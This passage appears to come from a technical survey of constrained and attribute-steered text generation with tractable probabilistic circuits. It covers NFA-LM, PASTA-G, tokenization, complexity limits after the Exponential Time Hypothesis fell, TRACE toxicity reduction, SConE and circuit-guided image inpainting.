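Sun and Meel use the rule that "Alice" and "Bob" must occur two positions apart. "Introduce Bob to Alice" has one accepting path. "Alice Bob Bob Alice" has two, because the automaton can match the first and third words or the second and fourth. Suppose a model picks each of four words independently and uniformly from "Alice", "Bob" and "other". Of the 81 possible texts, 32 satisfy the rule, so the correct probability is 32/81 = 0.395. The automaton has 36 accepting paths, so the recursion returns 36/81 = 0.444. It also makes each of the four texts with two paths twice as probable as the other valid texts. For texts of seven words, the recursion returns 1.11, which cannot be a probability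 because it is greater than 1.

For some NFAs the two counts agree. In the rule about the kth token from the end, only one guess can be right, so every valid text has exactly one accepting path. An automaton with this property is called unambiguous, and the recursion gives the exact probability of its rule. After a prefix, the automaton may be in several states at once, and the program adds up their lookahead probabilities. Ctrl-G cannot handle this rule for large k, but exact conditioning is still feasible because it needs only the NFA with k + 1 states, not the trillion-state DFA.

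No such shortcut is likely to exist for NFAs in general, because counting the texts of a given length that an NFA accepts is #P-complete. Sun and Meel cite a 1993 proof. The difficulty already appears with formulas made of alternatives, such as "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and not x₄". An NFA can read the values of the variables as a string of bits, pick one alternative and check it, so that it accepts exactly the strings that satisfy the formula. This takes only a few states per variable for each alternative. Counting the NFA's accepting paths gives the wrong answer, because a string that satisfies several alternatives has several paths. Counting the strings themselves is as hard as counting the solutions to a set of clauses that must all hold, which is #P-hard. The negation of any such set is a formula made of alternatives, and with n variables the two have 2ⁿ solutions in total, so counting one gives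 the other.

The bits in this construction can be independent coin flips, which an HMM with a single hidden state can generate. Conditioning on an NFA is therefore #P-hard even for a model this simple. The difficulty comes entirely from the rule, whereas the earlier hardness proof for autoregressive models used a trivial rule and a complicated model.

### Estimating the probability of an NFA rule

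Approximation is easier for an NFA than for a general autoregressive model. A program can quickly tell whether an NFA accepts at least one text of a given length. Researchers proved in 2021 that a randomized algorithm can also estimate the number of such texts to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time. Sun and Meel extended the method from counting texts to adding up their probabilities under an HMM. Their system, NFA-LM, uses these estimates to steer a language model as Ctrl-G does.

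Whole texts sampled from the HMM would hardly ever obey a strict rule, so NFA-LM samples only endings that the automaton accepts. It works backwards from the last token and stores a random sample of accepted endings for every pair of an automaton state and a hidden state. For each pair, it does the following:

1. It takes the stored endings of every pair that could come next and adds the token that leads there to the front of each.
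2. It discards some endings at random, so that the chance of keeping an ending is proportional to its probability under the HMM.
3. It removes duplicates. The automaton's states have a fixed order, and an ending counts only if it came through the first next state from which the automaton accepts the rest of it.
4. It divides the number of remaining endings by the sampling rate, which gives an estimate of the probability of finishing validly from that pair.

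The third step assigns each ending a single path, which Sun and Meel call its canonical run. In the example of "Alice Bob Bob Alice", the canonical run matches the second and fourth words, and the program ignores the other path. If the automaton has m states, an ending can arrive through at most m next states. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the total weight by at most a factor of m, so a moderate sample is enough for an accurate estimate. To guard against unlucky samples, the program averages the estimates in blocks and takes the median of the averages.

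The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. For any given text, with probability at least 1 − δ, every lookahead estimate along that text is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the HMM's exact value. The running time is of order

|V| · n² · m³ · h² · ε⁻² · log(nmh) · log(1/δ)

for a vocabulary of |V| tokens, texts of n tokens and h hidden states. The last step of generation checks the rule exactly, so a finished text always obeys it, however poor the estimates were.

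A second theorem covers the distribution of whole texts. It bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, by nε. Sun and Meel ran their tests with n = 64 and ε = 0.1, which gives a bound of 6.4. The distance can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require making ε 64 times smaller, which takes about 4,000 times as much computation.

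With these settings, the proof's formulas also require about 3.9 million sample sets per block and roughly a hundred blocks for every pair of states, which would not fit on a graphics card. NFA-LM took less than half a minute per text on one card, so the program presumably used fewer samples or a shortcut. The measured errors are therefore better evidence of its accuracy than the theorem is. A brute-force method computed the exact probabilities for 232 of the 500 test cases before a time limit, and the worst relative error among them was 0.00315. The other 268 were too large to check this way.

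### How NFA-LM performed

The 500 cases came from the ten families of rules, with up to 20 keywords, at most 50 NFA states and 1 to 64 tokens of text. Sun and Meel trained an HMM with 128 hidden states for each of two small open models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B. They gave Ctrl-G the smallest possible DFA for each rule and stopped any run after 256 seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the valid texts from 1 to 4.

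| Method | Valid texts, Qwen | Quality, Qwen | Valid texts, Gemma | Quality, Gemma | Seconds per text, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 190 | 1.89 | 227 | 2.70 | 1.0 |
| XGrammar (masking) | 500 | 1.75 | 500 | 1.84 | 2.5 |
| Ctrl-G | 226 | 2.58 | 217 | 2.71 | 155.6 |
| NFA-LM | 500 | 2.44 | 500 | 2.48 | 28.5 |

Ctrl-G mostly failed on the larger rules because it ran out of time or memory. Masking always produced valid text, but the text was often bad. For example, when a rule required some keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and", XGrammar wrote a complete sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated the word "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" near the length limit. NFA-LM finished the same sentence with "for her role and uses the style in the film".

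Ctrl-G's texts scored higher than NFA-LM's, which Sun and Meel attribute to Ctrl-G's exact probabilities. But NFA-LM's errors of at most 0.3% seem too small to explain the difference. Ctrl-G's average also includes only the rules it could finish, which were probably easier to write for.

With the rule in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied it in 306 cases (61.2%). Its valid texts scored 2.93, although GPT-5.6 Luna also assigned the scores. It took 1.9 seconds per text, so it could make about 15 attempts, each checked by a program, in the time NFA-LM needs for one text. The test did not measure how many of the remaining rules it would satisfy with those extra attempts.

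### Nested structure

A DFA cannot check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a different state for each number of open brackets. If the text has a maximum length, the depth is limited and a DFA can check it. With one kind of bracket, the DFA only has to count the open ones, so 65 states are enough for 128 tokens, plus one for texts that have already failed. With two kinds, it must also track their order. There are 2ᵏ ways to open k brackets, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets, so the number of states grows exponentially with the depth.

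Unfamiliar brackets are also difficult for language models. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, to write a short, correctly nested string with two kinds of brackets. All four did worse with pairs such as < > and { } than with the usual ( ) and [ ].

PASTA-G uses a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. At each step, the automaton replaces the top symbol on the stack with zero or more symbols. Each step depends on the automaton's current state, the next token and the symbol removed. The automaton accepts the text if the stack is empty at the end. Such automata can check text against any deterministic context-free grammar, including those of JSON and many programming languages.

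A lookahead table cannot have an entry for every possible stack, because there are exponentially many. PASTA-G instead stores entries for single stack symbols and combines them. Suppose v is on top of the stack and W is the rest. The automaton cannot read anything in W until it has removed v and whatever replaced it. Emptying the stack in d tokens therefore means getting rid of v in some number of tokens u, then emptying W in the remaining d − u:

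E_d(i, q, vW) = Σ_u Σ_{j, r} R_u(i, q, v → j, r) · E_{d−u}(j, r, W)

Here E_d(i, q, vW) is the probability of emptying the stack vW in exactly d tokens when the HMM is in state i and the automaton is in state q. R_u(i, q, v → j, r) is the probability of removing v in exactly u tokens and ending in states j and r. A program fills in the R table from short durations to long ones. Reading one token replaces v with other symbols and leaves u − 1 tokens to remove them, so each entry depends only on entries for shorter durations.

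For example, let each token be "(" or ")" with probability 1/2, and let the text end when its outermost bracket closes. One open bracket closes after one token with probability 1/2. It closes after exactly three tokens only through "())", which has probability 1/8. If two brackets are open and four tokens remain, either the inner bracket closes after one token and the outer one after three more, or the inner bracket closes after three tokens and the outer one after one more. The lookahead probability is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/8.

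For a stack of s symbols, one lookup takes on the order of n² · r² · h² · s operations, where r is the number of automaton states. Building the table also takes polynomial time, but the table can still be large, with n · r² · h² entries for every stack symbol. With 128 tokens and the 4,096 hidden states of GeLaTo's HMM, an automaton with one state and one stack symbol needs 2.1 billion entries. An automaton with ten states and ten stack symbols needs 2.1 trillion.

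Scribner and colleagues checked PASTA-G on one kind of bracket, using random HMMs with two hidden states and texts of 1 to 10 tokens. Every lookahead probability matched the sum over all possible texts. They also compared its time and memory use with those of Ctrl-G, for which the pushdown automaton was expanded into a finite one. Ctrl-G's time and memory grew exponentially with the length of the text, while PASTA-G's time grew quadratically and its memory linearly. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a DFA can handle one kind of bracket by counting. The expanded automaton presumably listed every sequence of stack symbols, including impossible ones. Two kinds of brackets would have been a fairer test. None of these experiments steered a language model or used the grammar of a real programming language.

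PASTA-G can be exact because a deterministic grammar gives each text only one parse. A general context-free grammar may give a text several parses, so a program that multiplies the grammar by an HMM counts parses instead of texts. Any NFA can be rewritten as a context-free grammar, so exact conditioning on general grammars is #P-hard as well. A 2026 paper by Meel and de Colnet gives the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for counting the texts of a general grammar. According to Sun and Meel, its best known running time is of order g¹⁴ · n⁵⁷ · ε⁻⁴ · log(1/δ) for a grammar of size g and texts of length n. Doubling the length multiplies this bound by more than 10¹⁷, so the scheme has no practical use in generation.

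Some rules do not even have an approximation scheme of this kind. If the rule is an arbitrary set of clauses over the tokens at different positions, deciding whether any text obeys it is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient program can estimate the probability that a model's text obeys such a rule to within any fixed factor, even if the model picks each token by a coin flip.

### Rules about characters, models of tokens

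People usually write rules about characters or words, but language models generate tokens, and the same string can correspond to many token sequences. "Snow" might be a single token, "s" followed by "now", or four separate letters. Banning the single token does not stop a model from writing the word in pieces, and requiring that token rejects texts that build the word from other tokens.

A DFA over characters is simple to convert to one over tokens. For each state and token, a program reads the token's characters starting from that state and records the state where they end. The resulting automaton is still deterministic, has no additional states, and accepts every tokenization of every valid string. The conversion behind the SQL automata of Dang and colleagues must work differently, since it increased the number of NFA states from 7,999 to 31,858. If the aim is to accept every tokenization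 of a valid query, the DFA with 57,263 states over characters could be converted directly. The memory failure therefore does not show that every DFA over tokens is too large for SQL, although the converted one could still have a great many edges.

Pushdown automata are harder to adapt. Scribner and colleagues point out that a tokenizer may split one grammar symbol into several tokens, which can make a deterministic automaton nondeterministic. A single token may also cover several symbols. For example, many grammars treat a space as a separate symbol, whereas most tokenizers attach it to the following word, and one token may consist of three closing brackets. The stack recursion divides the text at the point where a symbol leaves the stack. That point can fall inside a token that covers several symbols, where the table has no entry. Scribner and colleagues leave these problems to future work.

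Tokenization also affects what "the probability of a string" means, because a language model gives probabilities to token sequences. The probability of a string is the sum over all its tokenizations. If every substring were a token, a string of 30 characters would have 2²⁹ tokenizations, or about 537 million. An HMM can add up their probabilities quickly by working through the string from left to right, but a neural language model has no bounded state that would make this possible.

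### Limits that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The limits described so far rest on #P-hardness or NP-hardness, except for the lower bounds on DFA size, which need no unproved assumption. Some other limits on exact inference assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 1 such that deciding whether a formula with n variables, three in each clause, has a solution takes at least on the order of cⁿ steps in the worst case.

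The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm for this problem whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), scales roughly like exp(n/√log n). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found and that also counts the solutions.

One result that relied on the hypothesis concerns Bayesian networks, the models from which probabilistic circuits developed. The standard inference algorithm takes time linear in the network's size but exponential in its treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that efficient inference requires small treewidth. They took a constraint satisfaction problem, which asks for values that satisfy a set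 of conditions on pairs of variables, and turned it into a network with one node per condition and a chain of "and" nodes that combines them. The last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when the problem has a solution.

The "and" nodes follow the structure of the original problem, so they increase the treewidth by at most three. A known lower bound for constraint satisfaction therefore carries over to Bayesian networks. Kwisthout and colleagues conclude that the ETH would be false if some algorithm could handle arbitrary networks in time f(G) · |B|ᵉ, where f(G) is any computable function of the network's graph, |B| is the network's size, and the exponent e grows more slowly than t / log t for treewidth t. This theorem is still valid, but because the ETH is false, it no longer rules out such an algorithm. The same limitation applies to Kwisthout's (2015) extension of the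 result to finding the most probable values of a network's variables.

Inference in Bayesian networks is hard in general even without the ETH. Kwisthout and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it is NP-hard and that some versions are #P-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary networks would still imply P = NP, whereas an algorithm running in exp(n/√log n) steps does not.

The refutation matters most for networks whose treewidth grows slowly, for instance with the square of the logarithm of their size. The standard algorithm is much faster than exponential on such networks, so a proof that inference on them is NP-hard is unlikely. The ETH was the reason to think no polynomial-time algorithm could handle them, so it is again an open question whether one exists.

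Other results are affected less directly. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) shows that certain inference problems are among the hardest in two new complexity classes. The proofs do not need the ETH, but they are evidence of difficulty only if some problems in those classes have no efficient algorithm, and the ETH was one of the main reasons to believe that about classes of this kind.

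None of this makes exact inference faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the faster version of its algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could come close to storing a formula that large.

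## Can a circuit steer toward qualities that no rule defines?

Nobody can write a finite automaton that checks whether a text is hostile, political or typical of Abraham Lincoln, but a trained classifier can score a text for these qualities. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck describe TRACE, which uses a distilled hidden Markov model (HMM) to steer a language model toward high scores. As in Ctrl-G, the calculation is exact for the HMM, but keeping it exact requires a very simple classifier. The steering makes the desired quality more probable but cannot guarantee it.

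### The expected attribute probability

Let s(x) be a score between 0 and 1 for the text x, read as the probability that x has some attribute, such as being nontoxic. Conditioning on the attribute multiplies each text's probability by its score and rescales:

p(x | attribute) = p(x) · s(x) / Z,

where Z is the average score of the model's texts. Before rescaling, a text that scores 0.5 keeps half its probability, and one that scores 1 keeps all of it. A rule is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

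The step rule still holds if the expected attribute probability (EAP) takes the place of the lookahead probability. The EAP is the average score of all continuations, weighted by their probability:

EAP(prefix) = the sum of p(continuation | prefix) · s(prefix + continuation) over all continuations

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck illustrate this with the prefix "It's a pain". Suppose the language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. The word "in" is harmless, but here it often leads to a vulgar phrase, so its EAP is only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for "to". Multiplying each word's probability by its EAP gives 0.03 for "in" and 0.08 for "to", so "to" becomes the more probable choice.

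The same quantity is the best possible weight for a partial text in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls it the optimal twist function because it minimises the variance of the particles' weights. It is generally intractable, so users of SMC design a substitute by hand or train one.

### Why the score has to be simple

An HMM makes the sum over continuations manageable only if the score also has a suitable structure. With a neural classifier, there is no known way to compute the sum without scoring each continuation individually.

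Even logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is too complex. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing its average output is #P-hard even if the features are independent coin flips, so the difficulty comes from the classifier alone.

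Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. With large weights, the sigmoid jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a threshold, so its average determines how many subsets of the numbers add up to more than that threshold. Subtracting the counts for two neighbouring thresholds gives the number of subsets with one exact total.

TRACE avoids the sigmoid by giving every token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and multiplying the weights:

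s(x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

A classifier of this form is called factorized. As a circuit, it is one product node with an input for each position. Multiplying it by the HMM's circuit only requires multiplying each emission probability by the token's weight, so the combined circuit is no larger than the HMM's.

### How TRACE works

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states for GPT2-large, using 10 million samples. Sampling took about 18 hours and training took 2 hours, both on one graphics card. The same HMM can be used for every attribute, and a new attribute needs only a new set of token weights.

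To fit the weights for nontoxicity, TRACE uses GPT2-large's continuations of a set of prompts, scored by Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the fit is a linear regression on the logarithms of the scores. Errors on low scores count more on a logarithmic scale. If the classifier predicts 0.5, the squared error is 2.59 when the true score is 0.1 but only 0.35 when it is 0.9. When a quality is rare, as toxicity is, TRACE therefore scores its absence, so that the rare texts get the low scores.

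Before fitting, TRACE also pushes the scores toward 0 or 1. It converts each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by a scale b, adds a shift c, and converts back with the sigmoid. For nontoxicity, b = 10 and c = 3, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.95 and 0.3 becomes 0.004.

The next step is a backward recursion, as for rules but without an automaton. Let G_t(i) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position t, given that the HMM is in state i at position t. No tokens follow the last one, so G_n(i) = 1. For earlier positions,

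G_t(i) = Σⱼ move(i → j) · Wⱼ · G_{t+1}(j), where Wⱼ = Σᵥ emitⱼ(v) · w(v)

Here Wⱼ is the average weight of a token from state j. As with rules, a program computes this table once per attribute and length, and the forward algorithm then supplies the probabilities of the hidden states:

EAP(x₁ … x_t) = w(x₁) · … · w(x_t) · Σᵢ p(state i | x₁ … x_t) · G_t(i)

TRACE multiplies this by the language model's probability for the candidate and rescales, as Ctrl-G does with lookahead probabilities.

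The two-state HMM from the earlier examples shows the calculation for a text of two tokens. It starts in either state with probability 0.5. State 1 emits a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and state 2 emits them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose c is an insult with weight 0.2, while a and b have weight 1. The average weights are

- W₁ = 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92
- W₂ = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

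State 1 moves to state 2 with probability 0.2, and state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.4, so the expected weight of the second token is

- G₁(1) = 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.856
- G₁(2) = 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.728

If the first token is a, the HMM is in state 1 with probability 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.857, and the EAP is 0.857 × 0.856 + 0.143 × 0.728 = 0.838. The table adds a language model that prefers c:

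| First token | Language model | EAP | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.838 | 0.251 | 0.460 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.783 | 0.235 | 0.430 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.110 |

The tokens a and b have the same weight, but b has a lower EAP because it more often comes from state 2, which tends to produce insults. The probability of the insult c falls from 40% to 11%, but c remains possible. Only a weight of 0 would rule it out, and that would amount to a rule banning the token.

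### Less toxic text

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. GPT2-large continued each of 10,000 prompts 25 times, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model, here GPT2-XL. High perplexity suggests garbled text, but very low perplexity can come from repetition. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

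| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large alone | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.9 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

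GeDi and DExperts steer with additional language models trained for the attribute, and MuCoLa repeatedly revises sampled texts. DPO retrains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

The comparison with DPO is the most reliable, because Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck ran DPO themselves. They copied the results for the other methods from earlier papers, and those scores may not be on the same scale. For example, the copied result for PPLM is an average maximum toxicity of 0.520, so a method designed to reduce toxicity appears to make GPT-2 much more toxic. Changes to Perspective over the years could explain this.

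TRACE also reduced toxicity more than DPO on Gemma-2B, a newer model with 2 billion parameters. The share of 1,000 prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 23% to 2% with TRACE and to 6% with DPO. When GPT-4o mini rated the texts from 1 to 5, TRACE and DPO were nearly equal on nontoxicity (4.69 and 4.65), but DPO scored higher on fluency (3.94 against 3.72).

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from sharpening the scores. With the original scores, TRACE lowered the average maximum toxicity only from 0.385 to 0.353. Sharpening them before fitting lowered it to 0.187, and applying a similar transformation to the EAP at every step of generation gave the final 0.163. An exact expectation therefore had little effect on its own. Conditioning on the original scores is weaker than most users would want, because moderately toxic texts keep much of their probability.

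Because of the second transformation, the steps also no longer combine into a conditional distribution. A transformed expectation is not the average of the transformed expectations one token later, so the denominators in the step rule no longer cancel. The result is a heuristic with an adjustable strength, and increasing the strength lowers toxicity but raises perplexity.

TRACE takes about 1.2 times as long per token as the language model alone. Published figures for other methods are 2 to 3 times for GeDi and DExperts, 15 to 20 times for MuCoLa and 40 times for PPLM. Fitting a new classifier for TRACE takes about ten seconds, while training GeDi takes five hours. Yidou-Weng and colleagues later used the language model's own representation of the prefix to estimate the HMM's hidden state. With the same kind of classifier, this reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.163 to 0.152 and took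 1.14 times the original running time.

### Characters and combined qualities

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck also fitted classifiers for 76 characters from RoleBench, a dataset of questions answered in the style of real and fictional people. Each classifier took about three seconds to fit on about 300 question-answer pairs. An HMM with only 256 hidden states was enough. On GPT2-large, TRACE scored higher than a prompt describing the role for most of the characters.

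This result is weak evidence of good role-playing. The score was the average probability given by the classifier that had steered the text, so TRACE was optimising the measure used to judge it. The prompt contained an instruction but no examples, and GPT2-large was never trained to follow instructions.

The published samples, from Gemma-2B, suggest that the classifiers mostly change the vocabulary. When asked to define freedom in character as Thor, the steered model began "Loki, the son of Odin" and went on to describe Loki. As Twilight Sparkle, a cartoon pony, it wrote about friendship and love. A model prompted with ten examples answered in the first person and mentioned the pony's adventures in Equestria.

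Token weights make it easy to combine attributes. If two scores are both products of weights, multiplying each token's two weights gives a classifier for having both attributes, and its expectation is still exact. This treats the attributes as independent once the text is known. The experiment asked for text that was political and nontoxic:

| Steering | Average maximum toxicity | Average political score | Perplexity |
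|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Nontoxic | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Political | 0.379 | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |

Each kind of steering changed the score it targeted and left the other almost unchanged, and combining them worked about as well as using each alone. A separate classifier measured the political score, so this test is less circular than the one with characters. Steering doubled the political score, but only to about a third of the maximum.

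### Corrections that are too strong

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck found that toxicity fell as the HMM's fit to GPT-2 improved during training. *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, a 2026 workshop study by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, shows that a better fit can still produce worse text. The HMM is usually trained to maximise likelihood, the probability it gives to samples from the language model, but TRACE uses the HMM only to correct another model's choices.

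The guidance strength α multiplies the log-odds of the EAP. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased the average perplexity from 36.7 to 206.6 with the original TRACE HMM. In one of the paper's examples, the language model's most probable next word is "arena". The HMM gives too much probability to the continuation "of bloodshed" and too little to harmless ones, so TRACE picks a comma instead.

The study tests two other objectives. The first, reverse KL, samples texts from the HMM and rewards it when the language model also gives them a high probability. An extra term can reward variety so that the HMM does not collapse onto a few texts. The second objective minimises the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each sampled text. It penalises the HMM for both overestimating and underestimating a text's probability, whereas likelihood training always rewards a higher probability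 for an observed text.

The table compares HMMs with 512 hidden states. The two likelihood rows differ only in the training algorithm.

| Training objective | Log-likelihood (higher is a better fit) | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, expectation maximization | −6.09 | 0.149 | 7,355 |
| Likelihood, gradient descent | −6.11 | 0.147 | 55.7 |
| Reverse KL | −6.76 | 0.158 | 29.4 |
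| Reverse KL with variety term | −6.85 | 0.151 | 26.8 |
| Squared difference | −6.12 | 0.153 | 27.3 |

Toxicity hardly varies, but the HMM with the best fit gave by far the worst average perplexity, at 7,355. A few extreme outputs can dominate an average, so most of the text may still have been readable. In a separate count using larger HMMs, under 1% of outputs from the original TRACE HMM had a perplexity above 200. Stopping early was a more common failure, with 6.45% of its outputs having three words or fewer, compared with 0.34% after reverse-KL training.

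Liu and colleagues trace the early stopping to a hidden state that emits only end-of-text tokens. Its expected nontoxicity is 1, because a finished text cannot become toxic. The average over all hidden states is 0.069 for the next 32 tokens. Suppose stopping has an expected score of 0.999 and continuing has 0.069. At α = 1, TRACE favours stopping by a factor of about 14, which matters little if the language model assigns a very low probability to ending the text. At α = 5, the factor is about 450,000.

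The factorized classifier contributes to this problem because no weight exceeds 1, so each additional token can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. An expected score of 0.069 after 32 tokens corresponds to an average weight of about 0.92 per token, even though most text is harmless. A better training objective reduces the damage but does not remove the preference for short texts.

The HMM can also be much smaller. With stronger guidance, a 256-state HMM trained on one of the new objectives reached a toxicity of 0.150 and a perplexity of 26.5, compared with 0.187 and 36.7 for the original 4,096-state HMM at α = 1. All these experiments used GPT2-large and one attribute, and the study offers no theory of why the new objectives work better.

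### What token weights leave out

A product of token weights doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so "the critics hated the film but the public loved it" gets the same score if "hated" and "loved" are swapped. It can't represent negation either, because the weight of "not" is at most 1, so adding it before "stupid" can never raise the nontoxicity score. The HMM can learn which contexts tend to lead to "stupid", but the classifier still gives the word the same weight in every context.

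Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck measured this loss by fitting both a factorized and a neural classifier to the same scores. On toxicity, the cross-entropy error was 0.386 for the factorized classifier and 0.007 for the neural one. On political content, the errors were 0.0064 and 0.0003. The factorized classifier presumably does better on political content because political text has more distinctive words, while toxicity depends more on how words combine.

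Some richer scores still allow exact expectations. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) uses regression circuits, which add up weights for logical combinations of features, such as "the third token is 'not' and the fourth is 'stupid'". If the regression circuit is deterministic and follows the same tree as the probabilistic circuit, computing the expectation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. With different trees, the problem is #P-hard. Applying a sigmoid to the regression circuit's output also makes the exact expectation intractable, so the paper approximates it from the averages of the original output and its powers.

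Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck suggest using such circuits to improve TRACE. Attaching weights to the edges of a finite automaton would also keep the expectation exact. A small automaton could record whether the last token was "not" and, if so, give "stupid" a milder weight. The table would then need an entry for each pair of hidden state and automaton state, as it does for a rule.

### Keeping the neural score

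Other methods keep an accurate classifier and approximate the expectation. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck argue that computing the expectation exactly is valuable because TRACE had lower toxicity than GeDi and FUDGE, even though both of those methods use neural classifiers. Their own results give this argument limited support, because without the sharpened scores, TRACE's average maximum toxicity was 0.353, close to GeDi's 0.363 and higher than FUDGE's 0.302.

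SConE, the system in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, combines a neural classifier with a small exact calculation. For each of the most probable next tokens, it does the following:

1. It drafts a continuation with a smaller model that fills in masked words.
2. It builds a simple distribution around the draft, in which each position varies independently given the rest of the draft.
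3. It uses a circuit to compute the average embedding of the texts in that distribution. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token inside the classifier.
4. It scores the draft and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how the score would change if the draft's embedding were replaced by the average one.

The average embedding is exact for the simple distribution, but the estimated score is accurate only if the draft is representative and the classifier is nearly linear around it. SConE needs no training for a new attribute if a classifier already exists, but it has to draft and score continuations throughout generation.

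The tests of SConE used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and 400 prompts, with ten continuations each. The baseline was best-of-N, which generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation was 37.25% without steering, 2.75% with best-of-N and 0.25% with SConE. The same classifier steered and scored the text, so some of these gains may come from exploiting its errors.

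Like rejection sampling, best-of-N needs many drafts when the attribute is rare. SMC uses the score during generation, but after repeated resampling, most of its particles may descend from a few early ones. Earlier SMC systems for toxicity and sentiment trained additional networks to estimate the expected score. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids this training by building the reward into the distribution that SMC samples from.

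The weakness of best-of-N was clearest when the researchers reversed the task and asked for toxic continuations of harmless prompts. Best-of-N produced at least one toxic continuation for 37% of these prompts, compared with 88% for SConE. Across all these prompts, SConE's text had a perplexity of 23.9, compared with 14.0 for best-of-N.

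## Where else have circuits been used to impose conditions?

TRACE multiplies token weights into the inputs of a hidden Markov model (HMM). The same operation works in any smooth and decomposable circuit, whether its variables are tokens, pixels or robot movements. Researchers have used it to fill in missing parts of images, to choose actions, and to coordinate words that a model generates at the same time. Others build a circuit into a classifier or generate the output with a circuit alone.

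### Filling in images

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps.

Inpainting means filling in the missing part of an image so that it fits the rest. A program can easily keep the known pixels unchanged by pasting them over whatever the model produces, but making the new part fit them is harder. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the clean image from the noisy one. RePaint overwrites only the known pixels in that prediction, so their values influence the missing part only through later steps.

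*Image Inpainting via Tractable Steering of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Niepert and Van den Broeck, 2024) uses a circuit trained on clean images to predict missing pixels. Its system, Tiramisu, needs the distribution of the clean image given both the known pixels and the current noisy image. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel separately, so Tiramisu can express both as one weight for each possible value of each pixel. For a known pixel, the true value gets weight 1 and all others get 0. For a missing pixel, the weight of a value is the probability that noise would turn it into the value in the noisy image. One pass up the circuit and one pass down then give the exact distribution of every pixel.

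The two-variable circuit from earlier can represent an image with two black-or-white pixels. Suppose X₂ is known to be 1 and X₁ is missing. The noisy image shows 0 for X₁, and noise flips a pixel with probability 0.3. Given X₂ alone, X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.48. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.48 × 0.3 = 0.144 for X₁ = 1 and 0.52 × 0.7 = 0.364 for X₁ = 0. After normalizing, the probability that X₁ = 1 falls from 0.48 to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.364) ≈ 0.28.

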